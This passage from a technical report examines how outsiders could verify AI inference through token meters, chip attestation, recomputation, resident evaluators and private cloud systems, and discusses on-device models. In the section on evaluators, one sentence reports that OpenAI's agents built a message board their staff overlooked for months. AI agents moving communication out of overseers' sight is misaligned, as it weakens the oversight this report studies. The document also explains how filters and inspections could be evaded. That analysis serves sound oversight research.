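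A commercial basis means only that a company sells or uses something similar. Ansari therefore also rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, defined by three levels of capability and four roles (developer, deployer, user and someone who retrains the model). Ansari rated 13 of the 20 mechanisms adequate against a user with few resources, but 17 inadequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The other three (attestation, signatures on a model's tool use, and rate limits) gave partial protection against that deployer.

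The reason for these failures against state-level deployers also applies to Google and Meta. Most of the mechanisms depend on the platform that runs the model, and a state-level deployer can avoid that platform by running its own, as companies with their own data centres already do. At the middle level of capability, only attestation and tool-use signatures were adequate against a deployer.

The ratings are rough judgements. Ansari rates attestation as adequate against a deployer of medium capability but only partial against a weaker one, which seems odd because a weaker deployer should be easier to deal with. Overall, the ratings show that existing tools mostly help a company control its users, and that few give outsiders any control over the company. This pattern is more convincing than any single rating.

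### Metering use

The simplest mechanism is a meter. The serving software counts the tokens in each prompt, answer and any hidden reasoning, then records the count in the customer's account for billing. All four providers in Ansari's survey do this, so a regulator could ask for totals by model or type of customer. A company can run the same counter when it uses its own model internally, even though it sends no bill.

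An outside inspector would want to check the company's token totals against something the company finds harder to alter, such as the electricity meter. To do that, the inspector needs to know how many tokens the chip can produce per kilowatt-hour, which depends on both the chip and the model. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño processed almost five times as many tokens a second on GPT-OSS 120B as on Kimi K2.5, so the inspector's estimate could be off by that factor if the company reported the wrong model.

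Counters on the chip would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic, memory use and traffic between chips. Engineers use them for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. A second design puts a guard processor in a tamper-proof case between the chip and everything it communicates with. A third spreads small security blocks across the chip. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100, although Ansari thinks the blocks would need to be larger to resist attack.

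Engineers would have to fit and calibrate such a meter for every chip design. A partly full systolic array still passes numbers through its empty cells, while a GPU may skip that work, so two accurate meters could give different counts for the same answer. All buyers of a merchant chip can use the same meter design, but each company with in-house chips needs its own, which the company under inspection understands better than anyone else.

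### Attesting which model is running

A meter counts tokens without showing which model produced them. *Attestation* addresses this with a signed statement from the hardware about its software:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes the information needed to check signatures made with it.
2. When the machine starts, the chip accepts only firmware with a valid signature and records a *hash* of each program it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes.
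3. The serving software loads the model's weights and adds their hash to the record.
4. An outsider sends a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hashes. The number prevents the company from reusing an old statement.
5. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of an approved model and approved software.

Much of the hardware needed for outside oversight already exists, because cloud companies use it to reassure customers that their data is safe. In May 2026, none of the four providers offered it through their ordinary model APIs. Google has since announced the TPU 8tx for confidential inference. Certificates that would tie each answer to a particular model and prompt still need research.

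Each chip design also needs its own attestation system, because the key, the firmware and the way the chip loads weights differ. A company may store the same model with 8-bit numbers for one chip and 4-bit numbers for another, and the two files have unrelated hashes. An inspector would have to approve each version separately or check the program that converts between them.

In-house design creates a more serious problem here, because the signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the key. Nvidia vouches for an Nvidia GPU in a Google data centre, so Google would need to deceive or recruit Nvidia to forge a statement. Google vouches for its own TPUs, so it could forge one without another company's involvement. Ansari rates attestation as only partial against a state, partly because a state might break into the manufacturer's key system, but an in-house designer already runs that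 system.

A company could reduce this problem by letting an independent body create and hold the keys, using a published design for the security circuits, and giving a laboratory randomly chosen chips to take apart. These measures would not prove that the company had no other machines running a different model. An inspector would also need a complete count of the chips to establish that.

### Checking answers by recomputation

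Inspectors can also test a company's answers without trusting its chips, by running the model again:

1. The company deposits a hash of the model's weights, which prevents it from quietly changing them later.
2. It records each prompt and answer, along with the software settings and the random numbers used to pick tokens, and regularly publishes a hash of these records.
3. An inspector picks some of the answers at random.
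4. A machine that the inspector trusts runs the deposited model on the same prompts.
5. The inspector compares the results.

The inspector's machine already has the full text, so it can process the prompt and answer together, as in prefill, and calculate how likely the model was to choose each token. Checking therefore takes less machine time than generating the answer one token at a time.

If a company uses a different model for a share f of its answers, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

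1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a different model produced 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If it produced one in 10,000, the inspector would need to check about 30,000 answers for the same chance. The inspector can sample only the answers the company has recorded, so metering has to show whether they account for all the work the chips have done.

Honestly reported outputs from the same model don't match exactly, because chips round numbers and the result depends on the order in which they add them. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. A systolic array adds its products in a fixed order down each column, while a GPU often splits a long sum among many units and combines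 the parts. On some systems the order also changes with the number of users in the batch.

These differences are tiny, but sometimes two possible next tokens are almost equally likely and rounding determines which is chosen. If the machine then continued from the token it chose, the rest of the answer could be completely different. Inspectors avoid this by checking each token against the text the company recorded, so one mismatch doesn't cause others.

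They still have to decide how many mismatches to accept. Suppose an honest answer recomputed on a different chip has a mismatch in one token out of 200, and an answer from a cheaper substitute model has one in 50. In answers of 1,000 tokens, the honest one would have about 5 mismatches and the substitute's about 20, so they would be easy to tell apart. In answers of 50 tokens, both would usually have no more than two, so they would be hard to tell apart. A substitute that behaves almost exactly like the approved model would be even harder to catch.

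Using the same type of chip and the same software as the company would make the comparison much stricter. If the company also wrote its kernels to add numbers in a fixed order, which would slow them somewhat, the results could match exactly. An inspector can buy the same Nvidia GPU as the company, and can now rent a TPU, but nobody outside OpenAI can buy a Jalapeño. The inspector would need to borrow one from OpenAI, the company under inspection, accept the looser comparison, or use a simulator that reproduces the chip's rounding. OpenAI has a Jalapeño simulator, but it predicts the chip's speed rather than its rounding.

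A company can produce a cryptographic proof that a particular model gave an answer, which avoids rerunning the model. Ansari finds that this method still requires orders of magnitude too much computation for frontier models.

### Reports, standards and resident evaluators

The easiest remedy to introduce would be to require companies to report how much inference capacity they own. Executive Order 14110 is a partial precedent. It required owners to disclose the location and total computing power of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. About 7,500 Jalapeño chips, drawing 9 megawatts, would reach this threshold at their peak 4-bit speed. The order did not specify the number format. If a company counted 16-bit operations instead, and the chips performed them at a quarter of the speed, it could install about 30,000 chips before it had to report them. The order also counted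 only capacity "for training AI", so an owner of inference-only chips might have argued that it did not have to report them.

A better rule would explicitly cover in-house chips and require companies to report the chips' number, location, memory capacity and memory bandwidth. Officials could compare the reported numbers with shipments from the foundry and the contractor, and visit some sites without notice. This would show which companies have the most capacity for inference, but not what their models do.

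Common attestation standards would go further. Without them, each in-house chip needs its own checking tools, and a regulator has to learn a new system for every company. Software already has this problem. Ansari found that the four providers each offer output filtering in a different way, so a rule written for one does not fit the others. A standard could specify the form of the signed statement, how companies identify model versions, and who may hold the keys. But it would take effect slowly, because an update can't add missing circuits to chips already in data centres.

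Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a third approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026): a law that would place evaluators inside frontier labs and require risk assessments and outside testing. An evaluator with access to the scheduler, the serving records and the engineers could learn which models are running, even if the chips had no special circuits for this. This is probably the most useful remedy available now for companies that design their own hardware.

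Outside oversight would still depend on how much the evaluators could see. OpenAI's own staff overlooked for months the message board that its agents had made, so outsiders given only office space and building access could miss as much. They would need their own monitoring tools and the right to inspect internal use as well as public services. Ansari also draws lessons from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies and the reporting of mistakes is separate from legal liability. If a lab paid its evaluators or could remove them, they would have little more independence than its employees.

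### Privacy, secrecy and cost

Inspecting inference can expose what individual people ask, whereas inspecting a training run mainly exposes a company's data and methods. In Ansari's view, monitoring every request is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. This objection is strong against recomputation, which needs the text of prompts and answers, but much weaker against metering, which needs only totals.

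Inspectors could limit the intrusion by running the check on a sealed machine inside the data centre that reports only whether the answers match. They would still depend on companies keeping the text. By default, OpenAI keeps records for detecting abuse for 30 days and Google keeps them for 90, but OpenAI has agreed to keep nothing for some customers. Inspectors would have to leave those customers out or require OpenAI to break those agreements.

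Outside oversight can expose companies' secrets. Sastry and colleagues warn that a central record of who has how much compute, and what they use it for, would be an attractive target for spies. Inspecting an in-house chip also reveals its design and kernels, which competitors would like to see. Governments can misuse the information too, and an oppressive one could use a chip registry to decide who may run AI at all. These risks are good reasons to limit reports to very large fleets and to let inspectors see sensitive details on site without taking copies.

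The costs vary widely. Recomputing a few thousand answers a day would be a trivial expense for a company that serves billions of tokens, and token counters already exist. Secure circuits are expensive because every chip design needs them and specialists have to test each version. Google could spread that cost over millions of TPUs, but for a smaller developer it would add to the fixed design cost that already makes an in-house chip hard to justify.

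## Private inference in the cloud

The attestation hardware that inspectors could use is part of *confidential computing*, which uses hardware to stop a machine's operator from reading data and model weights while the machine processes them. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor must decrypt data before computing on it. Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the program in an *enclave*, a part of the machine that the machine's administrators and other software cannot read. *Private inference* is inference in which the operator cannot read the user's request or the answer.

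### The path of a request

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that are too demanding for the device itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes what happens to each one:

1. The phone asks for a small group of servers. Each supplies an attestation of its software, and the phone rejects any server whose software is not on a public list.
2. The phone encrypts the request to keys that only the security hardware in those servers can use.
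3. It sends the request through a relay that another company operates, with a single-use credential in place of the user's name. The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple.
4. A server decrypts the request in protected memory and runs the model.
5. The server returns the answer and deletes the data. It also picks new random keys for its storage at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

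Each step gives the user some assurance and leaves something to trust.

| Step | What it establishes | What the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Check the attestation | A chip with a valid key has reported approved software | Whoever made the key, and the quality of the software |
| Encrypt to the hardware's key | Networks and other servers on the way cannot read the request | That nobody can extract the key, and that the phone's own software is honest |
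| Use the relay | Apple cannot tell which address a request came from | That the relay's operator and Apple do not pool their records |
| Run in protected memory | Administrators have no ordinary way to look inside | The chip, and everyone who designed and built it |
| Delete the data | The approved software contains instructions to delete them | That the instructions work and no other copy exists |

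The last step gives the weakest evidence, because no test can prove that a copy doesn't exist. Apple's case rests on what it left out of the servers, which have no remote login for engineers and no general-purpose logging. Only specific, pre-approved measurements can leave them. The security company Trail of Bits accepted much of the design, but its *PCC* (2024) points out that the promise to keep nothing can hold only for inference, because models trained on the requests would retain some of the data.

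### Promises and encrypted computation

A company can also promise not to keep logs, as OpenAI does for some customers. This costs almost nothing, but the company's software still handles the text in readable form, and outsiders usually can't check the promise. The company may also break it by accident. Apple gives the example of an engineer who turns on detailed logging to fix a network fault and captures thousands of requests.

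*Fully homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the user can read, so the user doesn't have to trust the server's hardware to keep the data secret. *Multi-party computation* splits a calculation among several companies, which can reconstruct the data only if enough of them collude. Both methods work for small tasks, such as producing a digital signature, but *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that modern inference takes millions to billions of times more computation than such tasks. It concludes that for the foreseeable future any practical system will have to run the model on readable data, so users will have to trust the maker of the hardware.

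Confidential computing adds far less overhead. Google advertises almost no loss of performance on its newest confidential system. The main drawback is that the service is harder to run, because engineers cannot log in to find out why a server has failed, and every new software version has to go through the approval process.

### Apple's move to Google's data centres

At first, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In January 2026 Apple and Google jointly announced that the next generation of Apple's models would build on Gemini (Google, 2026). By March Apple had reportedly asked Google to run the new version of Siri on Google's servers. MacRumors' *Apple Asks Google to Run Siri on Its Servers* (2026), citing The Information, gives two reasons. Apple had designed the chips in its private servers for consumer devices, so they were poorly suited to a model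 as large as Gemini, and the servers took longer to update than ordinary ones.

On 8 June Apple announced that it was extending the system to Google's cloud (MacRumors, *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers*, 2026). Apple's devices run the smaller models, and Apple's own servers remain in use. The most demanding work, including complex reasoning and tasks in which the model uses other software, goes to Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres. These are Blackwell GPUs, paired with Intel CPUs (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, 2026).

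Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains how the company intends to keep its privacy promise in a data center it doesn't run. Apple devices send data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a permanent record of every Google machine in the system, which makes it harder for someone to add a tampered machine undetected. Where a compromised component could leak user data, the attestation relies on at least two *roots of trust* from independent companies. A root of trust is hardware that the rest of the system trusts without further proof. At launch the Google servers lacked some protections, which Apple planned to add gradually during a summer preview.

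For the hardest Gemini-based tasks, therefore, Apple uses neither its own chips nor Google's TPUs. It has given up control of the hardware, but its promise has become easier to believe. Apple could have forged the evidence alone on its own servers, but would need help from at least one other company to forge it on Google's.

### Google's Private AI Compute

*Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) announced Google's counterpart on 11 November 2025. The system runs Gemini on TPUs to process sensitive material such as private messages, ambient sound and screen contents.

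In Google's system, a request passes through a relay run by another company to a front-end server, then to a server that chooses a TPU. The answer goes through a safety filter on its way back. All of Google's servers on this path except the TPU machines use enclaves on general-purpose processors, and Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) identifies the enclave technology as AMD's. Google built its own protection for the TPUs, starting with the sixth generation, and describes it as comparable to a typical enclave.

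Google's design differs from Apple's mainly in who checks the servers. An iPhone compares a server's software with a public list. In Google's first version, the phone instead checked that the server could use a particular secret key. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after verifying its attestation against Google's own reference values. Users therefore had to trust Google to do that check properly. Google published hashes of the server software, but a hash doesn't reveal what a program does.

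Google hired the security company NCC Group to examine the system before launch. Ten consultants spent 100 working days on it, including writing the final report. Anderson and colleagues, who wrote the report, found that an attacker might be able to identify users from the timing of traffic through the relay, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that the traffic of so many users hides the pattern. The consultants judged the protection against a rogue employee strong, since no single administrator could get at the data. They also concluded that Google "as a whole organization" could still choose to expose the data, for example by approving altered server software. They considered this unavoidable because Google designs and builds the TPUs.

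In September 2026 Google published a fuller technical description of Private AI Compute, a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit. According to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026), devices will be able to verify the software before they send personal data. This brings the system closer to Apple's.

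Google also plans to give the system a lasting memory. Until now, the system has erased everything at the end of each task. Google will instead store each user's past context in encrypted form, and only the user's devices will hold the keys. When the model needs the context, an enclave will decrypt it temporarily, use it, add anything new and encrypt it again. An assistant could then continue a conversation on another device, but a flaw in the enclave could expose months of a user's history instead of a single request.

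### The TPU 8tx and its AMD host

The TPU 8tx, which Vahdat introduced in November 2026, brings confidential computing to companies that rent or install TPUs. Google is aiming it at governments and regulated businesses that want to run or fine-tune models on private data. The 8tx uses the same silicon as the TPU 8t, Google's training chip, but has a different network and a different *host*, the general-purpose processor that prepares data and passes work to the accelerators. Google had given no prices or delivery dates as of 12 November, according to *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* in Tom's Hardware.

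The host matters because prompts and weights pass through it on the way to the TPU. If an administrator could read the host's memory, securing the TPU would do little to protect them. In the 8t and 8i, the host is Axion, a processor Google designed itself. Vahdat had presented this in April as an advantage because it let Google optimise the whole system. For the 8tx, Google switched to AMD's EPYC processors.

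AMD's processor encrypts the memory of each *virtual machine* (a software-defined computer that shares a physical one with others) so that the operator can't read it. It also extends this protected area to the TPUs. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains that the system checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to the protected memory. According to AMD, prompts and weights stay encrypted in the host's memory and on their way to the TPU, where hardware isolation protects them instead.

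Google hasn't explained the change. The likely explanation, according to TechRadar, is that Google had already built its confidential computing around other companies' processors. All the confidential virtual machines Google lists as supported use AMD or Intel processors rather than Axion. Google's security engineers had also examined the firmware of AMD's security processor in depth, and AMD chips already protect Private AI Compute and some of the Nvidia machines Google Cloud rents out. To use Axion, Google would have had to build and test equivalent protections before selling a product whose appeal is that customers can trust it. ServeTheHome's explanation is that AMD's chip matches the TPU's connection speed. That explains why Google chose that AMD model over a newer one, but not why it chose AMD over Axion.

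Google therefore probably chose AMD for its maturity, not for outside verification. Even so, the choice suggests that designing a chip isn't enough to make customers trust it. People trust a security processor largely because others have spent years trying to break it, and a new in-house chip hasn't had that testing.

AMD's processor can confirm that a TPU has a genuine Google identity, but it can't check the TPU for a hidden way to leak data. Google's customers still have to trust Google's design, and Google has not published some important security details.

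How much this matters depends on where the 8tx is. *AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Mark Lohmeyer of Google Cloud promising privacy "even from the underlying infrastructure". In Google's own data centres, Google runs that infrastructure and designs the accelerator. But Google will let selected customers install the 8tx elsewhere. If a developer put its weights on an 8tx in another company's building, it would mainly want protection from that company. Google would then be an outside chip designer, as Nvidia is, and its signature would give the developer much more assurance.

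### When a company vouches for itself

The table shows how the roles are divided in these systems. It also includes a system run by sol pbc, a small company that makes a journal application.

| System | Promises not to look | Runs the building | Designs the host | Designs the accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, original | Apple | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple | Google | Intel | Nvidia |
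| Private AI Compute | Google | Google | AMD | Google |
| TPU 8tx in Google's cloud | Google | Google | AMD | Google |
| sol pbc's journal service | sol pbc | Microsoft | AMD | Nvidia |

Anderson and colleagues point out that a chip's designers can always build in a hidden channel for extracting data, so Nvidia has this power as much as Google does. But Nvidia doesn't run the data centers or networks where its GPUs operate, and would probably need an accomplice to collect the leaked data. Google already controls both for its own TPUs, so in-house design gives an existing power to the company best placed to use it.

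For most threats, such as a hacker or a dishonest administrator, the barriers are the same whoever designed the chip. The designer matters if the company itself decides to look at users' data, or if a government orders it to.

*confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a service that takes the opposite approach. sol pbc runs a small model on machines it rents from Microsoft. Before its journal application sends anything, the application checks AMD's signature on the processor's report, a signed record of what the machine loaded at startup, and Nvidia's evidence about the GPU. If a check fails, the application sends nothing. The expected values are part of the open-source application on the user's computer, so sol pbc can't change them without releasing a new version that anyone can inspect. A company without its own chips can thus offer more independent evidence than a large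 company that designs everything itself, though its users still have to trust AMD and Nvidia.

Public software logs are probably the most useful way for companies that design their own chips to make their promises more credible. Because an iPhone sends requests only to servers running listed software, Apple couldn't secretly add a program that records them. It would have to list the program and then release it for inspection within 90 days. Apple could still use a new version before outsiders have examined it. A log also covers only software, so it would not expose a hidden channel in the chip.

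Outside audits can be more thorough, but it is easy to overestimate what they cover. NCC Group's review left out the AMD platform and the phone applications. Apple publishes an audit report every quarter on how it prepares and verifies its servers, but the auditor gives no assurance about the AI services themselves. Apple and the company NCC Group reviewed both paid for their own audits.

Of these measures, only a second company's root of trust directly targets the problem of a company vouching for itself. Its value depends on what the second company checks. Suppose two companies each have an independent 1% chance of being compromised. If an attacker needs both companies' keys to forge a statement about the software, the chance of a forgery is 0.01%. But if both companies' chips handle readable data, a hidden channel in either chip is enough to leak it, so the chance of a leak is about 2%.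 Apple's requirement for two roots gives this protection against forgery. The 8tx is partly exposed to the higher risk of a leak, because AMD's host and Google's TPU both process the customer's data.

Bounties, which reward researchers for reporting flaws, have already worked. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that Apple paid $150,000 for a serious flaw that could have undermined the system's privacy guarantees. A researcher found it using Apple's public tools for testing its server software. This is good evidence that publishing the software helps, and that a server can run exactly the approved software and still be insecure.

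Other weaknesses are harder to find by reading software. In a *side channel* attack, an attacker learns something from timing, memory use or the size of messages without breaking the encryption. Someone with physical access may be able to tamper with a chip or its memory. Old firmware can contain flaws that the manufacturer has since fixed, so sol pbc's application refuses processors with firmware below a minimum version. Apple spreads requests across servers so that its systems can't direct a particular person's data to a particular server. An attacker who broke into one server would get a small, random share of requests instead of a chosen target's.

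Finally, the user's device performs the checks. Apple and Google write the software on their phones, and that software handles each request before encrypting it. iPhone users already have to trust Apple not to copy their messages at that stage. Server attestation made by the vendor itself therefore adds less risk for Apple's customers than for an outside company, such as a bank that rents a TPU.

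### Privacy and misuse monitoring

The stronger the protection, the harder it is for a provider to notice that someone is using its model to plan a crime. The argument is:

1. Providers detect much of the abuse of their models by reading requests and answers.
2. Private inference prevents them from reading either.
3. Abuse that they would otherwise have detected therefore goes unseen.

The first premise is true, since OpenAI and Google both keep records to detect abuse. The second is true of a company's staff, but software inside the enclave has to read a request to answer it, and can also check it for abuse.

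The safety filter in Google's Private AI Compute runs in an enclave and checks each answer for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted material. Such a filter can block an answer without showing it to anyone.

An abuse filter's mistakes are harder to deal with when no person can look at them. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are abusive. A filter that catches 90% of the abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else would flag 900 abusive requests and about 100,000 innocent ones. On an ordinary service, staff could examine a sample to see what the filter gets wrong. On a private one, the company can block everything the filter flags or recheck those requests with a larger model inside the enclave. Rechecking would add little computation, since it would apply to only about one request in a thousand, but the engineers would still have few real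 examples with which to improve either model.

A filter that keeps no record of past requests also can't detect a harmful project that someone has split into many harmless-looking questions. Google's planned memory could in principle let a filter check a user's earlier requests. But that would mean using the user's private history to judge them, which many people would find hard to reconcile with the promise of privacy.

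Limits on accounts catch some of what filters miss. Google's system uses a separate server to confirm that a device is genuine and to limit how many requests it can make. The server gives the device an anonymous token, which the device then presents with its request. Apple's single-use credentials rely on *blind signatures*, which let a company sign a number without seeing it:

1. The device picks the number m that it wants signed and a random number r, and sends the company m × rᵉ, where e is the company's public key.
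2. The company signs by raising this to the power of its private key, d. The result is mᵈ × r, because the two keys cancel out for r. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed large number.)
3. The device divides by r and is left with mᵈ, a valid signature on m.

When the device later presents m and its signature, the company can confirm that it signed the number but can't tell for whom. The company can still refuse to issue credentials to an account it has banned. But if a filter inside the enclave catches someone asking for help with a weapon, the credential doesn't reveal which account to ban. Limits also do little against a person who spreads requests across many accounts, which Ansari includes among the main threats from users.

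Aggregate reports let the company see patterns without seeing any individual user's data. Google already collects statistics from Private AI Compute with *differential privacy*, which adds enough random noise to a total that one person's data hardly affect it. It could count blocked requests the same way. If the noise were usually below 100, a rise from 10,000 blocked requests a day to 12,000 would be obvious, and the company could tighten its filters. However, the noise would hide a single determined attacker, who may be enough to carry out the most dangerous kinds of misuse.

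Attestation can also show that the safeguards were running. If the attested software includes the filter, a customer or regulator can check, without reading any requests, that they go through it. An ordinary service gives outsiders no such evidence. But attestation shows only which filter ran, not how well it worked. If the company publishes the filter so that researchers can test it, attackers can practise against it too.

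Together these measures can block many harmful answers and reveal broad trends, but they can't identify individual abusers or reconstruct what they did. The loss of that ability is greatest on services open to the public. A bank that rents a TPU 8tx can still read its own employees' requests and look for misuse. Google can't, but a host rarely reads its tenants' data anyway. The 8tx does make it harder to detect a customer fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

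A provider can reduce what it needs to see by limiting what the private service can do. Summarising a user's messages carries much less risk than autonomous work in cybersecurity or biology. A provider could exclude the strongest abilities in those fields from its private service, as OpenAI already withholds some of them from unvetted users.

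## Inference on phones, cars and other devices

*On-device inference* means running a model on the user's own phone, computer, car or other device. Requests don't reach a provider, so their privacy doesn't depend on a provider's promise not to read them. However, users are limited to models that fit the device. On-device inference also raises the question of who, if anyone, can oversee a model that doesn't run in a data centre.

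### What fits on a phone

A phone usually serves one person at a time, so it can't share each read of the weights across a batch of users. A model with 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 2 GB, and the phone reads all of it for every token. With a memory bandwidth of 75 GB a second, it can produce at most 75 / 2, or about 37, tokens a second. Long conversations lower the limit. If each token adds 100 kilobytes to the KV cache, a conversation of 10,000 tokens adds 1 GB to the data the phone reads for each new token, and the maximum falls to 25 tokens a second.

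Apple's A19 Pro, the chip in the iPhone 17 Pro, has a memory bandwidth of 76.8 GB a second, according to MacRumors (2026). Apple (2026) announced in September that its successor in the iPhone 18 Pro, the A20 Pro, has 50% more bandwidth and twice the AI processing power. That is about 115 GB a second, enough for at most 58 tokens a second from the same model. By the roofline formula, the new phone could process prompts up to twice as fast but write answers only 1.5 times as fast.

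Capacity is a separate limit, because the model shares the phone's working memory with everything else that is running. Apple has two on-device language models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion. The larger model would take up 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so Apple keeps it in flash storage, where the phone also keeps photos and apps, and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

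An ordinary mixture-of-experts model would be very slow with this arrangement, because it picks new experts for each token. If flash supplied 4 GB a second and each token needed 1 GB of new experts, the phone would generate four tokens a second. Apple's model instead picks a set of experts when it processes the prompt, copies them into working memory and changes them only occasionally.

Qualcomm, which sells its chips to many phone makers, also relies on mixture-of-experts models. HotHardware's *Qualcomm's NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* reports that Qualcomm's newest AI processor supports conversations of up to 32,000 tokens and models with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active per token. At 4 bits per parameter, such a model takes up 15 GB of memory, more than most phones have. Qualcomm also advertises speeds of up to 220 tokens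 a second but doesn't name the model. A phone that reads 100 GB from memory each second could reach that speed only if it read less than half a gigabyte per token (fewer than a billion parameters at 4 bits each) or used speculative decoding.

Google has published less about its current phones. The version of its Gemini Nano model on the 2025 Pixel 10 had nearly 4 billion effective parameters, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), and could run only a smaller part of itself when speed mattered more than quality. Boone and Rathi (2026) do not give the latest version's size in *The Pixel 11 series*, but they report that Google's new Tensor G6 chip has 50% more computing power for AI and runs on-device AI tasks up to 3.5 times as fast. The extra computing power explains less than half of that speedup, so the model and its software presumably account for much of it.

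### What fits in a car

A car has more room and power than a phone, but its driving software has to react within a fixed time. If the car's chip reads 400 GB a second from memory and the software has to react 30 times a second, it can read at most about 13 GB of weights for each reaction, however much memory the car has.

Tesla designs its own driving chips, and most of its current cars use the AI4, which has about 16 GB of memory. In *Tesla AI5 taped out, Elon Musk shares first look at next-gen chip*, Alvarez (2026) expects the next chip, the AI5, to have about nine times the memory and five times the bandwidth. Tesla finished designing the AI5 in April 2026, but the chip will go first into its Optimus robots and computing clusters. TechRadar's *Elon Musk reveals Tesla's powerful new AI5 chip* reports that Tesla won't have enough AI5 chips for its car production lines until mid-2027. Electrek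 notes that even the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, uses the AI4.

### How far local models trail the frontier

The best models that fit on a good laptop or gaming PC are probably six months to a year behind the frontier on benchmarks, and further behind in long, unsupervised work. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Small models have improved quickly since then. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) points out that this Chinese open-weight model, which takes up 13.5 GB at 4 bits, scored the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It scored one point below an open-weight model with 1.7 trillion parameters.

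Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. For example, in its data, Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, which is small enough for a phone, scored 61% on a test of graduate-level science questions in August 2025, ten months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60%. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 77%.

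Reports from people who use local models for work are mixed. In *Running local models is good now*, Boykis (2026) estimates that Google's open-weight Gemma 4, running on a laptop with 64 GB of memory, handled coding tasks at about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) reports that a professional GPU bought for a small software company paid for itself within three months. But Ellis couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised, because they got stuck in endless loops and made things up. These faults were worst when the models were compressed to fit consumer GPUs.

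An office with a larger machine can run models closer to the frontier. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters, and Matsuoka notes that aggressive compression lets it fit on workstations. At 4 bits per parameter it takes up 372 GB, but each token uses only 40 billion parameters, or 20 GB.

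The table gives the upper limits that memory bandwidth sets for one user, assuming 4-bit weights and no speculative decoding. The laptop and workstation bandwidths are typical of expensive machines.

| Hardware | Bandwidth | Model | Read per token | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 115 GB/s | 4 billion parameters | 2 GB | 58 |
| Laptop | 400 GB/s | Gemma 4, about 4 billion active | 2 GB | 200 |
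| Laptop | 400 GB/s | Qwen 3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 30 |
| Gaming GPU (RTX 5090) | 1,800 GB/s | Qwen 3.8 27B | 13.5 GB | 133 |
| Workstation | 800 GB/s | GLM-5.2, 40 billion active | 20 GB | 40 |

### Closed devices and open machines

People often use "local AI" for two different arrangements. On a *closed device*, the maker designs or chooses the chip, signs the software, supplies the model and can update or withdraw it. On an *open machine*, the owner can load any open-weight model, and nobody else can turn that model off.

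A closed device depends on *secure boot*, in which the chip starts only software that the maker has signed. That software controls what else can run and which updates can be installed. Some makers also protect the model itself. Qualcomm's chips support encrypted models, which makes it harder for the device's owner to copy the weights or remove the model's safeguards.

The customer owns the chip in a closed device, but its maker keeps much of the control over the built-in model. When Apple launched its new assistant, Siri AI, in September 2026, it used this control to withhold the assistant from iPhones, iPads and watches in the EU. Apple said it was looking for a way to offer Siri AI there that preserved users' privacy and security. It did not list Macs among the excluded devices, possibly because the EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on Apple for iPhone and iPad software but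 not for Mac software.

Macs also show that designing the chip doesn't make a device closed. Apple designs the processors in both the iPhone and Boykis's laptop, but Boykis could install a Google model on the laptop without asking Apple or Google. Many Pixel phones are closed only until their owners unlock the startup process and install a different operating system.

| Device | Who chooses the model | Who can change or withdraw it | What outsiders can learn about its use |
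|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Maker | Maker | Data the car sends, and crash reports |
| Phone | Maker for built-in features, owner for apps | Maker for built-in features, app developer or store for apps | Little, unless the phone or an app reports it |
| Laptop | Owner | Owner | Almost nothing |
| Small office server | The firm that owns it | The firm | Almost nothing, though the firm can log its staff's requests |

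A car is the most closed of the four. In April 2026, Tesla began sending a new version of its driving software to cars it had already sold, according to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*. Owners can't replace that software with another company's.

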